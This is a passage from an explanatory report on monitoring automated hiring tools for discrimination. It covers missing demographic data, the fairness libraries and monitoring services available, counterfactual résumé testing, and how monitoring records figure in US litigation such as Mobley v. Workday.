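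For now, an EU employer that wants to monitor outcomes by ethnicity probably has the clearest legal position if it asks applicants itself, keeps the answers in a separate database that few staff can open, and shares only totals. The legal wording fits an employer that holds readable ethnicity data better than a system in which nobody does. However, the use of the data must be strictly necessary, so an employer may have to explain why it didn't choose a less intrusive method. The EDPB and EDPS expect data protection authorities to take the lead in supervising the use of Article 4a, so an employer could ask its national authority first. The EDPB and the European Commission planned joint guidelines for 2026 on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together.

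### When applicants decline to answer

All of these methods except guessing depend on people answering. Missing answers make the results less precise, and can also make them wrong.

According to He and colleagues, the hardest case is when a person's group affects whether they answer, for example because members of a minority trust the process less. This distorts the group's apparent share of applicants, but not necessarily its selection rate. Suppose 40 of 200 minority applicants pass, a rate of 20%, and half of the 200 answer. If those who passed and those who were rejected are equally likely to answer, the data will show about 20 passes among 100 people, which is still 20%.

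The selection rate goes wrong when an applicant's *result* affects whether they answer. In this example, majority applicants answer 60% of the time whatever their result. Minority applicants answer 60% of the time if they passed and 35% if they didn't:

| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants who passed | 40 of 200 (20%) | 240 of 800 (30%) |
| Passed and answered | 24 | 144 |
| Rejected and answered | 56 | 336 |
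| Pass rate among those who answered | 24 of 80 (30%) | 144 of 480 (30%) |

The true impact ratio is 0.67, but the answers show a perfect 1.00.

This conflicts with the advice on consent. Applicants can consent more freely if they are asked after they know their result, but those who were rejected then have a reason not to reply. He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much hiring results affect people's willingness to answer. Asking at the time of application gives better statistics and is easier to justify if the employer relies on Article 4a instead of consent.

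Statistical corrections help only in some cases. One common correction gives more weight to the kinds of people who answered less often. In the example, across both groups, 60% of applicants who passed gave an answer, compared with 54% of those rejected. Weighting the answers to correct for this changes both groups' pass rates to 28%, so the gap remains hidden. The method fails because the weights don't account for the fact that the rejected applicants who didn't answer came mainly from the minority. It works better when the reason for not answering is something the employer can see, such as education.

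Another option is to predict the missing answers from other details about the applicant, but this brings back the errors of guessing. He and colleagues would make any predictions only inside the protected calculation, so that no guess about an individual remains afterwards.

The most cautious method is to report the range of possible rates, as Gerchick and colleagues did for New York's audits. Here the minority's true pass rate could be as low as 6%, if all the rejected applicants who didn't answer belonged to the minority, or as high as 71%, if all the successful applicants who didn't answer did. That range is far too wide to act on, but an employer can narrow it with outside information, such as a reliable estimate of the minority's share of applicants.

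A monitor should at least report the response rates beside each ratio, separately for applicants who passed and those who didn't. The difference between 60% and 54% was small, but it was the only visible sign of a problem.

In countries whose official registers record people's origin, a national statistics office could compile results by group even when applicants haven't answered questions about ethnicity. The employer would send the office a list of applicants and their results, and the office would return only group totals. The list would contain no answers about ethnicity, so sending it shouldn't breach the ban on sharing such data with other parties. But the employer would need a legal basis for sharing the names, and the office would need legal authority to match them to the registers.

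## Which monitoring tools exist, and what can they do?

An employer that has outcome data and knows its applicants' demographic groups can calculate an impact ratio in a spreadsheet. Software helps with tasks such as repeating the calculation for hundreds of jobs, estimating the uncertainty, raising alerts and keeping records. None of the tools below clearly does all of this. Only findhrAPI has a published trial on real job applications. No tool's documentation describes a correction for repeated checks.

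### Free libraries for saved data

Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas are free libraries for the programming language Python. A data scientist exports a table of applicants, runs one of the libraries on it and gets results for each group. The libraries don't repeat the calculation automatically, so an employer that wants monthly figures has to schedule it and store the results.

**Fairlearn** takes a hiring tool's decisions and each person's group, and calculates a measure such as the selection rate for each group, along with the difference and ratio between groups. *Confidence Interval Estimation*, part of Fairlearn's user guide, works through an example with only 18 people. The model selects 5 of 7 people in group A (71%) and 5 of 11 in group B (45%), a ratio of 0.64.

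Fairlearn estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It draws 18 people at random from the original 18, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the rates. It does this 100 times. In the example, the middle 68% of the results run from 50% to 89% for group A and from 33% to 58% for group B. The guide warns that overlapping intervals don't show that two groups are equal, and that more resampling can't correct for unrepresentative data, which is a problem in hiring when many rejected applicants decline to state their group.

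Fairlearn can also compare combined groups, such as older women. Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* recommends showing the number of people beside each result, because some combinations may include very few.

**Aequitas** calculates selection rates and many kinds of error rate, according to its page on PyPI, the main index of Python software. In hiring, the error rates require a column showing whether each applicant was really qualified, which the employer rarely knows about the people it rejected. The selection rates are therefore the most useful part for monitoring.

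**AI Fairness 360**, from IBM, offers measures of bias, explanations of those measures and algorithms to reduce bias, as PyPI's *aif360* describes.

Employers should be careful with these libraries' bias-correction methods. One method in Aequitas, for example, sets a different cut-off score for each group. An American employer that used it to equalise men's and women's results on a hiring test would break the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

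Fairlearn is the most actively maintained of the three. Its version 0.14.0 came out on June 7, 2026, according to piwheels' release list, *fairlearn*. The latest version of AI Fairness 360 in October 2026 was still 0.6.1, which piwheels' *aif360* dates to April 8, 2024. Aequitas 1.0.0, released on January 30, 2024, was the current version on PyPI in May 2026, according to Safety CLI's *Aequitas*. Its developers may still be changing the code without issuing releases. The formulas in an old release don't go out of date, but the release may stop working with newer versions of Python.

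Aequitas, like most such libraries, is for yes-or-no decisions. Researchers have built smaller toolkits for ranked lists. Cachel and Rundensteiner's *FairRankTune* presents the toolkit of the same name as a resource for auditing and experiments. The hyperFA\*IR toolkit accompanies a 2025 research paper and tests whether a ranking from a limited pool of candidates could be due to chance, according to PyPI's *hyperFA\*IR*.

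The limited pool matters when few people apply. Suppose 20 men and 10 women apply for a job and the top six places all go to men. A test that treats each place as a separate draw with a two-thirds chance of a man gives this result a probability of 8.8%. But each man who takes a place leaves fewer men for the next one, so the correct figure is 6.5%.

### Monitoring services with bias alerts

Companies that run their own models often pay for a service that monitors for errors and changes in the data. Some of these services also measure bias. They suit vendors better than employers because they need direct access to the model's decisions.

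Amazon's SageMaker Clarify is one example. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, explains its alerts in four steps:

1. The customer sets an allowed range for a measure, such as a gap in selection rates between −10 and +10 percentage points.
2. At regular intervals, such as every two days, the software calculates the measure from the latest decisions.
3. It uses bootstrapping to put a confidence interval around the result.
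4. It raises an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range.

The last step prevents many false alarms, but it also makes the alerts less sensitive than customers may expect. In the earlier example of a logistics company, 30% of men (150 of 500) and 21% of women (84 of 400) passed after an update to the tool. The 95% confidence interval for that nine-point gap runs from 3.3 to 14.7 points. With an allowed range of five points either way, the interval overlaps the range, so the company would get no alert. If the true gap stayed at nine points, the company would get an alert in only about 28% of months. A customer should therefore set a range much narrower than the gap it wants to catch.

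Amazon closed SageMaker Model Monitor, which runs the checks, to new customers on July 30, 2026, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*. Existing customers can keep using it, but Amazon plans no new features. The cloud consultancy Classmethod (2026) lists the same closing date for Clarify itself. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* suggests replacing Model Monitor with open-source monitoring code combined with Amazon's dashboard and alert services, which leaves more of the work to the customer.

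Fiddler AI, which sells model monitoring software, is still developing its product and issued a release on July 14, 2026. Its 2024 guide, *Fairness*, describes how the software then handled combined groups. The software calculated an impact ratio for every pair of groups, displayed the lowest and compared it with 80%.

When a monitoring tool shows the lowest of many groups' selection-rate ratios, that ratio can look alarming by chance. For example, two sexes and six ethnic groups make 12 combined groups. If each had 50 applicants and a perfectly fair hiring tool passed 30% of applicants overall, the lowest ratio would typically be about 0.5. An employer therefore needs a significance test before acting on the lowest ratio.

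### How FairMon turns a rule into an alarm

FairMon recalculates its results as each decision arrives. Baumeister and colleagues, mostly at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, published it in 2026 and made the code public. Its users write rules in RTLola, a language that engineers also use to monitor drones and computer networks.

A rule that the gap between women's and men's selection rates must not exceed ten percentage points could look like this:

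```
input passed : Bool
input woman : Bool
trigger abs(passed.prob(given: woman)
          - passed.prob(given: ¬woman)) > 0.10
```

The first two lines specify two yes-or-no facts that the software will receive about each applicant. The rest calculates the gap between the share of women who passed and the share of everyone else who passed, regardless of which is higher. FairMon raises an alarm whenever the gap is above 0.10. A live chart marks the alarms with red bars.

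The rule would raise many false alarms at the start. If the first man passes and the first woman doesn't, the gap is 100 points after two applicants. FairMon can reduce this problem by mixing in a starting assumption about the pass rate (the "prior") with a chosen weight (the "confidence"):

estimated pass rate = (number who passed + prior × confidence) / (number who applied + confidence)

With a prior of 0.5 and a confidence of 24, the software calculates pass rates as if 24 men and 24 women had already applied and half of each group had passed. After the first man passes and the first woman fails, the estimated pass rates are 13/25 and 12/25, a gap of only four percentage points.

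Before building FairMon, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) tested these settings on simulated hiring data in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*. The monitor raised no alarms for an employer that hired 50% of both men and women. When another employer hired 50% of men and 20% of women, it raised constant alarms from about the 85th time step. This was an easy test because the gap was so large, with an impact ratio of 0.40 for women. Many real disparities are much smaller.

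### Windows, smoothing and false alarms

Whether FairMon ever raises an alarm can depend on whether it measures the whole history or a recent window. The earlier example tool had 200 male and 100 female applicants a month, and its pass rate for women fell from 30% to 18% in October. With a limit of five points, FairMon would raise no alarm using the whole year's data, because the gap is only three points at the end of December. With a one-month window, it would raise an alarm at the end of October, when the gap is 12 points.

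The shorter window includes so few applicants that a fair tool would show a gap of more than five points at the end of about 37% of months. Adding a prior of 0.3 with a confidence of 100 cuts this to about 11%. But it also shrinks the real 12-point gap to six points, because the 100 women are now averaged with 100 imaginary ones. The chance that the gap is above the limit at the end of October falls from about 92% to 64%.

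When a tool uses the whole history of applications, the prior matters less as applications accumulate. In a one-month window, the prior keeps the same influence because the number of real applicants doesn't grow. FairMon lets users combine a window with a prior, so they should check how much of a real gap the prior would hide.

The FairMon paper doesn't describe confidence intervals or a correction for repeated checks. The false alarm rates above are for a single check at the end of each month, and a monitor that checks after every applicant will raise more false alarms. RTLola can calculate a new value from the previous one, so a programmer could probably write the betting test described earlier as a FairMon rule, though that would take more skill than writing the simple rule above.

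### What FairMon's demonstrations establish

The first of FairMon's two demonstrations used records from COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Among people who later reoffended, the monitor compared how often the software had rated members of different racial groups as high-risk. FairMon's new commands shortened the rule for this comparison from 30 lines to 13.

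In the 2025 paper, Baumeister and colleagues replayed the same COMPAS records in date order. The monitor couldn't give a result for the first two years, because it takes that long to know whether a prediction was wrong. It then detected a disparity in less than a month. An employer would have a similar wait if it measured fairness by later job performance, but not if it measured selection rates.

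The second demonstration used a European Union database in which large online platforms report their decisions to remove or restrict content. Throughout December 2025, Google's Play Store handled more than 90% of cases in Italian and English automatically. For German, the share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends. A monthly average would have hidden this pattern, which suggests a shortage of human moderators at weekends.

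These demonstrations show that FairMon can process real records and make patterns visible, but not how often it would raise false alarms about a hiring tool or how quickly it would find a moderate disparity. The researchers tried different settings on simulated applications for university seminars, looking for ones that raised far more alarms about a method that picked students at random than about one that kept men's and women's acceptance rates equal. With a limit of ten points and a confidence of 80, the random method set off 187 times as many alarms. But random selection doesn't discriminate, so an employer would want to treat those alarms as false.

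Short rules can still contain mistakes. The FairMon paper gives a formula that compares people who did reoffend, but the line of code that follows compares people who didn't. It also prints the COMPAS rule in place of the rule for content languages. A lawyer or statistician should therefore check what a rule measures before an employer relies on it.

FairMon reads ordinary data files, so an employer could try it on exported hiring records. It has no built-in protection for sensitive data, though its developers list adding it as future work.

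### findhrAPI and the FINDHR protocol

FINDHR was an EU-funded research project on discrimination in automated hiring that ran from November 2022 to January 2026. Its free Python library, findhrAPI, is the only library covered here that was made specifically for hiring. According to FINDHR, it can change rankings to make them fairer, monitor results, and explain why a candidate received a particular rank.

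The monitoring part measures who applies, how the tool ranks or selects them, and whom the employer hires. It can calculate exposure in rankings and results for combined groups, and it uses the split-answer method described earlier to protect sensitive data. He and colleagues designed it and ran it on real applications at InfoJobs, which stood in for the independent third party.

Their design also puts a confidence interval around each group's rate. If *n* people in a group applied and a share *p* of them passed, the 95% interval is

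*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This formula fails for very small groups. If none of eight disabled applicants passed, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the true rate were certain. The researchers recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which would run from 0% to about 32%. Both intervals describe one group at one time, so neither tests the difference between groups or corrects for repeated checks.

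findhrAPI seems to be closer to a research release than a finished product. In November 2025 its public code page showed only two "commits" (saved sets of changes). Users had to download the code and build the package themselves, although the developers planned to put it on PyPI. InfoJobs built its own dashboard with the commercial program Tableau, and another employer would probably have to do similar work. Now that the project has ended, an employer should also ask who will fix faults.

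The project's Equality Monitoring Protocol is a set of guidelines, not a program. It combines legal and technical methods for checking a hiring system while it is in use, according to *Project “FINDHR”* (2022, since updated) by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. Separate guides cover software development and auditing. *Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation*, an entry in the EU's research project database, CORDIS, lists drafts of the protocol for everyone who works with automated hiring systems. It also lists a monitoring demonstrator for two companies, apparently Adevinta, the group behind InfoJobs, and the recruitment firm Randstad.

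In January 2026 the University of Amsterdam, one of the project's partners, announced that all these resources were free to use. The protocol still depends on an independent body to collect applicants' answers, and the project's software can't supply one.

### Scoring the same résumé twice

The tools above compare different people, while counterfactual testing compares two versions of the same application that differ in only one detail. The tester might score a résumé with the name Michael, then score it again with the name Michelle. If the score changes, the applicant's qualifications can't be the reason.

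The tester repeats this with many résumés and counts the pairs in which only one version passes. Suppose 1,000 résumés produce these results:

| Result | Number of résumés |
|---|---|
| Both versions pass | 260 |
| Only the man's version passes | 40 |
| Only the woman's version passes | 15 |
| Neither version passes | 685 |

The men's pass rate is 30% and the women's is 27.5%. If the name made no difference, the 55 résumés with different results should divide about equally. The test statistic, *z*, is (40 − 15)/√55, or 3.4, which is strong evidence that the name matters. With 1,000 real men and 1,000 real women, the same pass rates would give a *z* of only 1.2, because differences in their qualifications add random variation.

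The method has other advantages over outcome data. An employer can use it before launch, when a fault can't yet harm real applicants. It requires no sensitive data about real people. It also works for groups that rarely apply, since the tester can produce enough résumés for them. Testers could start with the artificial résumés that FINDHR created from real ones donated by 1,100 people.

Language models need an extra check because they may give the same résumé a different score each time. The tester should score some résumés twice without changing anything. If 30 in 1,000 switch from pass to fail or the reverse, a similar number of switches after a name change is weak evidence that the name affected the scores, unless most of them go in the same direction.

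A test can detect only the effects of cues that the tester changes. In the logistics example, the updated tool marked down applicants with breaks in employment, which affected more women than men. Changing Michael to Michelle would leave the employment dates the same, so both versions would get the same score and the tool would pass. If the software removes names before scoring, a name test will never show a difference, whatever else the model does.

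The tester could change the employment dates as well, but then the two candidates no longer have the same experience. A difference in their results may or may not be discriminatory, depending on whether the job requires unbroken employment, which the test can't determine. Names are also imperfect cues, because a name can suggest social class or age as well as ethnicity. The method is hard to apply to some tools, such as assessment games, which score how people play and may have no name to change.

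Résumé tests also don't show who saw the job ad, which files recruiters opened or how much difference a few points make at a particular cut-off, unless the tester includes the employer's part of the process. Outcome monitoring covers all of these and would have caught the fault at the logistics company, but a gap it finds may be due to real differences in qualifications.

An employer can therefore learn more by using both. If women pass less often than men and changing the name lowers the score, the tool is probably reacting to sex itself. If women pass less often but the name makes no difference, the employer should look for another feature that differs between the groups, or for a change in who applied. If the name affects the score but women pass as often as men, the employer should still investigate, because stronger qualifications among the women who applied could be offsetting the effect.

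### Commercial auditors: the example of Warden AI

Specialist companies sell bias checks to vendors and employers. One of them, Warden AI, describes its service in a catalogue run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The OECD doesn't vet or endorse the entries, so the following are the company's own claims.

According to the OECD's entry *Warden AI*, the company continuously audits hiring software and shows the results in live dashboards and reports. It argues that annual audits are not enough because even a small update can introduce bias. It says it combines independent data with data from live or past use. It promises customers a third-party audit trail and says the service will help them "win more deals, faster".

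Unlike a software library, an outside auditor can provide a test that the vendor doesn't control. An auditor that tests many products with the same data could also compare them. But the vendor pays the auditor and wants a result that reassures buyers.

The entry gives too little detail to judge the method. It doesn't identify the fairness measures, describe how the company handles uncertainty or explain what "continuous" means in practice. Warden AI acknowledges that its results depend on the data and that it sometimes has too little data for certain groups. The catalogue had no accounts from users of the service. A buyer should ask how many people each result is based on, what share of the data comes from the buyer's own applicants, and what triggers an alert.

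### How the tools compare

A dash in the table means that the documents cited above don't mention the feature, so the tool may still have it.

| Tool | Live or batch | Ranking measures | Uncertainty estimates | Correction for repeated looks | Combined groups | Privacy protection | Exportable records | Evidence from real hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Batch | – | Bootstrap intervals | – | Yes | – | Result tables | – |
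| AI Fairness 360 | Batch | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Aequitas | Batch | – | – | – | – | – | Charts | – |
| SageMaker Clarify (closed to new customers) | Scheduled batches | – | Bootstrap intervals | – | – | – | Reports | – |
| Fiddler AI (2024 guide) | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| FairMon | Live | – | None; optional smoothing | – | Yes, if the user writes the rule | Future work | Through plug-ins | None; earlier version used simulated hiring data |
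| findhrAPI | Scheduled batches | Exposure | Intervals in the design | – | Yes | Split answers | Group results | InfoJobs trial |
| Warden AI (own claims) | "Continuous" | – | – | – | – | – | Reports and audit trail | – |

The missing correction for repeated looks at the data is easier to add than it looks from the table. An employer can take the counts from any of these tools and apply a stricter threshold or a betting test with only a few lines of code. Privacy protection is much harder to add later because it affects how the employer collects the data.

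Live monitoring also has limited value for most employers, because they receive too few applications for one job to learn much from an hourly update. A company with 900 applicants a month would probably benefit more from a scheduled Fairlearn calculation with a sound alert rule than from a live chart with no alert rule.

### Do the tools agree, and do they make hiring fairer?

No independent study appears to have run these tools on the same hiring data and compared their alerts, or to have measured whether employers hire more fairly after adopting one. The InfoJobs trial tested whether the system was technically feasible and did not measure any change in who got hired.

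Tools can give different results for the same data even when their calculations are correct. The logistics company's figures for March give an impact ratio of 0.70, so a tool that applies the four-fifths rule would raise an alert. FairMon with a ten-point limit and a one-month window would show no breach at the end of the month, because the gap is nine points. SageMaker Clarify with an allowed range of five points wouldn't raise an alert either. The differences come from the settings, and a vendor could choose the ones that make its product look best.

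Before buying a monitoring tool, an employer can compare the options using last year's hiring records. It makes a copy of the records and, from October onward, changes a random third of the women who passed to rejections. It then runs each tool on both versions, month by month. The results from the altered copy show how long each tool takes to find a known fault. If the original records contain no known problem, the results from them give a rough idea of how many alerts the employer would have to investigate in an ordinary year.

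## How do monitoring records serve as evidence in a discrimination case?

A disparate-impact claim depends on how whole groups fared, but a rejected applicant usually has only a rejection email. The employer and the vendor have the scores, settings and outcomes. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant evidence during a stage called discovery, so monitoring records can help either side.

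No US court appears to have decided after a trial whether an AI hiring tool had a disparate impact. The leading case, *Mobley v. Workday*, is nearly four years old, and the two sides spent part of 2026 arguing over who had to supply the data.

### Which records matter at each step

Under Title VII, the applicant first has to show that a specific practice causes a significant disparity. The most useful record is a count of who entered and who passed the software's stage, because balanced hiring totals are no defence if that stage had a disparate impact. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion, an impact ratio of 0.68. The employer then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white candidates. The Supreme Court held that these promotions didn't excuse the exam's effect on the people it had eliminated.

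An employer can't block this step by keeping poor records. If the parts of a hiring process can't be separated for analysis, Title VII lets the applicant challenge the whole process as one practice. An employer that never logged its screener's results might have to justify the whole process, from the knock-out questions to the interview.

**Job-relatedness and business necessity.** In the second step, the employer has to justify the practice. For this it needs evidence that scores predict job performance, which selection rates don't provide, and a version log showing that it validated the model it was using.

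For the third step, rescoring the same applicants with another version of the tool can show that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that was equally effective. In the logistics example, the vendor's old version passed 116 women in February, and the new one would have passed the same number of men but only 86 women. If the company had seen those figures and kept the new version, an applicant could point to the old one as the alternative, but would still have to show that the old version chose equally good staff.

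| Step | Record | Helps the applicant if | Helps the employer if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity | Selection rates for the software's stage, by job | The gap is large and unlikely to be chance | The rates are similar |
| Cause | Settings, versions and results of other stages | The gap began with an update or a new cut-off | The gap comes from another stage |
| Business necessity | Validation study and later job ratings | The study covers another job or an old version | Scores predict performance in this job |
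| Alternative | Results of rescoring with other versions or settings | The employer refused a fairer version that worked as well | The alternatives worked less well |

**Age claims** under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over, are narrower. An employer can defend a practice by proving that it rests on a "reasonable factor other than age", and it doesn't have to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Monitoring can still matter because a 2012 EEOC regulation lists the employer's efforts to assess and reduce harm to older workers among the signs that a practice is reasonable.

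Records for an age claim should include exact ages or narrow age bands. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), a federal appeals court allowed workers over 50 to claim that a practice harmed them compared with everyone younger, including people in their forties. Other appeals courts had refused such comparisons. The InfoJobs trial put everyone over 37 in a single group, so its data couldn't have supported a comparison like the one in *Karlo*.

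### Mobley v. Workday: can a vendor be liable?

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability. A federal court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because it didn't adequately explain why the law covered Workday or which practice caused a disparity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Mobley then filed a more detailed complaint.

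Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's disparate-impact claims against Workday, a hiring-software vendor, to proceed in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). Federal discrimination law counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself.

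Lin compared Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet company hasn't taken part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. A log of which features were turned on, and who set each criterion, would show whether the software took part in the decisions.

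Mobley had no selection rates, so he relied on his record of rejections across many employers, research on bias in algorithms, and the timing of the rejection emails. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Judge Lin found this enough to make the claim plausible, which is all a complaint has to do. It wouldn't be enough at trial, because one man's rejections don't show how often the software advanced other applicants.

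Chang (2026) defends the agent theory in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay in the Stanford Law Review Online. One objection is that the EEOC has withdrawn its guidance on hiring software and courts no longer have to defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Chang replies that the theory rests on the ordinary legal meaning of "any agent". The reply is strong because Lin relied on the statutes' wording and earlier cases.

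A harder objection is that an agent normally works under someone's control, and employers can't direct or inspect Workday's model. Chang argues that a right of control is enough even if unused, and that employers have that right because they can reconfigure features, audit results, override recommendations or end the contract. But Lin decided that an earlier appeals court ruling protecting individual supervisors from liability did not cover Workday, partly because Workday's customers allegedly did not control its tools tightly. An appeals court may have to decide how much control the law requires.

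### The nationwide age claim

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead as a collective action, which other applicants can opt into. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

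The proposed collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through the platform since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday said about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its system in that period, according to the law blog Labor and Employment Law Insights. That figure counts applications from people of all ages, so it doesn't show how many people could join.

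Workday argued that its software doesn't recommend anyone and that customers can switch off or ignore its AI features. Lin replied that whether the system disadvantages older applicants is a question common to all of them, however much weight each employer gives the results. The standard at this stage is low, and the order's only direct effect was to let the applicants' lawyers notify others. Workday can ask the court to break up the collective after discovery.

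That later decision may depend on whether the software has a similar effect across employers. In the pymetrics study, only about a tenth of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. If Workday's results for older applicants varied as much, the company could argue that the software had no common effect. The applicants would need figures for each job and each software version to show that the same component caused the gaps.

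### Rulings in 2026

On March 6, 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age act allows disparate-impact claims only from employees and not from job applicants. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have agreed with Workday's reading in other cases (HR Dive, 2026). In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the ruling immediately to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, according to Law360's list of reports on the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. That court could still reverse the ruling later, so the age claim remains uncertain.

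Workday denies the allegations and told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools aren't trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That statement is relevant to whether Workday discriminated intentionally, but it doesn't answer a disparate-impact claim.

On June 22 Lin let claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act proceed, even though many of the applicants live and sought jobs outside the state. The applicants allege that Workday designs and runs the screening tools from its California headquarters. Lawyers at Duane Morris, a firm that defends employers, explain on *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that under this ruling an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. Lin also allowed a disability claim based on stand-ins such as employment gaps and medical leave. She struck a new race claim for Asian American applicants because it went beyond the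 changes to the complaint she had permitted.

None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminate. The applicants have also asked to turn the case into a full class action, which would include people without requiring them to opt in. Workday filed its opposition on November 10, and the hearing is set for March 9, 2027, according to a New Zealand consultancy's analysis, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026).

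### Who has to hand over the data?

The applicants asked for Workday's own bias tests and its customers' applicant data, both of which would help with the first step of their claim. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests.

The customer data is probably the more important of the two, because it would show what happened to real applicants. Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand. CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that Workday's standard contract says the customer owns the content. Lin asked for a second look at whether Workday still possessed the data, since it is stored on Workday's own servers. Strydom reports that the answer in July was again no, because the data is in password-protected customer accounts that Workday's contracts prevent it from freely accessing.

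The applicants can subpoena the employers instead, but some organisations that received subpoenas said the applicants should get the data from Workday (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, another Duane Morris analysis). Beeler encouraged the two sides to work the problem out together. A contract that let the employer export the full log wouldn't remove such disputes, but it would make clear that the employer could produce the data.

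Beeler ordered Workday to produce workforce reports and federal contractor documents about its own staff. These records are a poor substitute for applicant data, but she considered them relevant to whether Workday knew of possible disparities, because it uses the same AI tools in its own hiring.

### What legal privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers secret if they were made to get or give legal advice. It protects the communications, but not the underlying facts. A manager can refuse to reveal what she told the company's lawyer about a screening tool, but she can't refuse to reveal what the tool did.

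Workday persuaded Beeler that its bias tests were protected. The company's lawyers had directed the tests and selected the data, and only people who needed the results for legal advice could see them. Beeler reasoned that releasing the material could reveal the lawyers' thinking. She also rejected the argument that Workday had given up the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet.

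This is a generous reading of privilege. A lawyer's choice of test data may well reveal a legal strategy, but the tool's response to that data seems much more like a fact. Other courts may rule differently. Favro, in *AI Governance*, contrasts the ruling with a copyright case against OpenAI, where the court treated a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs as a business document even though lawyers were apparently involved. Favro also says that Beeler thought the bias tests had some value as evidence but were "not the best evidence" of disparate impact.

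Privilege is a poor fit for continuous monitoring for several reasons:

- A monthly report that recruitment managers use to run the tool has a business purpose, so sending a copy to a lawyer wouldn't protect it.
- Wide circulation can destroy confidentiality, and so can publication. New York City's posted audit summaries obviously can't stay secret.
- Employers that rely on a test in their defence generally have to disclose it and related material. They can't show the court the good results and hide the bad ones.
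- The applications, scores and outcomes remain available in discovery, and an applicant's expert can calculate the selection rates from them.

A related protection covers material that lawyers prepare for an expected lawsuit, but a court can order disclosure of the factual parts if the other side has a substantial need for them and no reasonable substitute. Federal courts have mostly refused to create a special privilege for companies' self-criticism.

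Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing. That makes sense for an investigation after a serious alert, but if an employer did all its monitoring this way, the recruitment manager might never see the alerts, and the employer would have to give up confidentiality to use the results. In California, where a court can consider the quality of anti-bias testing or the lack of it, an employer may badly want to use them. An employer could keep routine monitoring open and ask its lawyers for confidential advice on what an alert means.

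### Does monitoring help the people suing?

Employers have reason to worry that monitoring records will be used against them. If a dashboard shows an impact ratio of 0.70, applicants can cite that figure instead of needing the raw data and an expert to calculate it. The dashboard is also evidence that the employer knew about the disparity.

In the 2024 order, Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because awareness of a practice's harmful effects on a group isn't enough to prove intent. But if a manager sees that a pointless criterion is excluding women and keeps it, a jury may still treat this as one piece of evidence that the manager wanted the result. Intentional discrimination exposes an employer to compensatory and punitive damages, which Title VII doesn't allow for disparate impact alone. The age act doubles back pay for wilful violations, including reckless ones,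 and a file of unanswered alerts could support a claim of wilfulness.

An employer that monitors and does nothing may therefore be worse off than one that never monitored. Not monitoring is also risky, because the disparity exists whether or not anyone measures it, and the evidence grows with every month of applications. US courts often treat a gap of two or three standard errors as enough to suggest that it isn't due to chance. In the logistics example, the gap in March was 3.1 standard errors. If nobody had noticed for a year, it would have been 10.6, and about 430 women would have lost their chance of an interview instead of 36.

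Destroying the records or failing to keep them is risky too. Federal rules require employers to keep hiring records, and a court can penalise a company that loses evidence after it should have expected a lawsuit. Under the Uniform Guidelines, agencies may infer that a selection process has an adverse impact if the employer hasn't kept the required impact data and a group is underrepresented in the job. That inference is less of a threat now that the federal government has retreated from disparate-impact enforcement.

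Under federal evidence rules, an applicant generally can't use an employer's later improvement to prove that the earlier practice was unlawful. The rule may not cover the analysis that led to the improvement, so the employer should still expect to explain the monitoring alert.

### Ricci v. DeStefano and the risk of correcting results

Another objection is that acting on an alert can itself be discrimination. In *Ricci*, New Haven threw out the results of two promotion exams for firefighters. On the captain exam, 16 of 25 white candidates (64%) and three of eight Black candidates (37.5%) had passed, so the ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate was 0.59. On the lieutenant exam, the ratio was 0.54.

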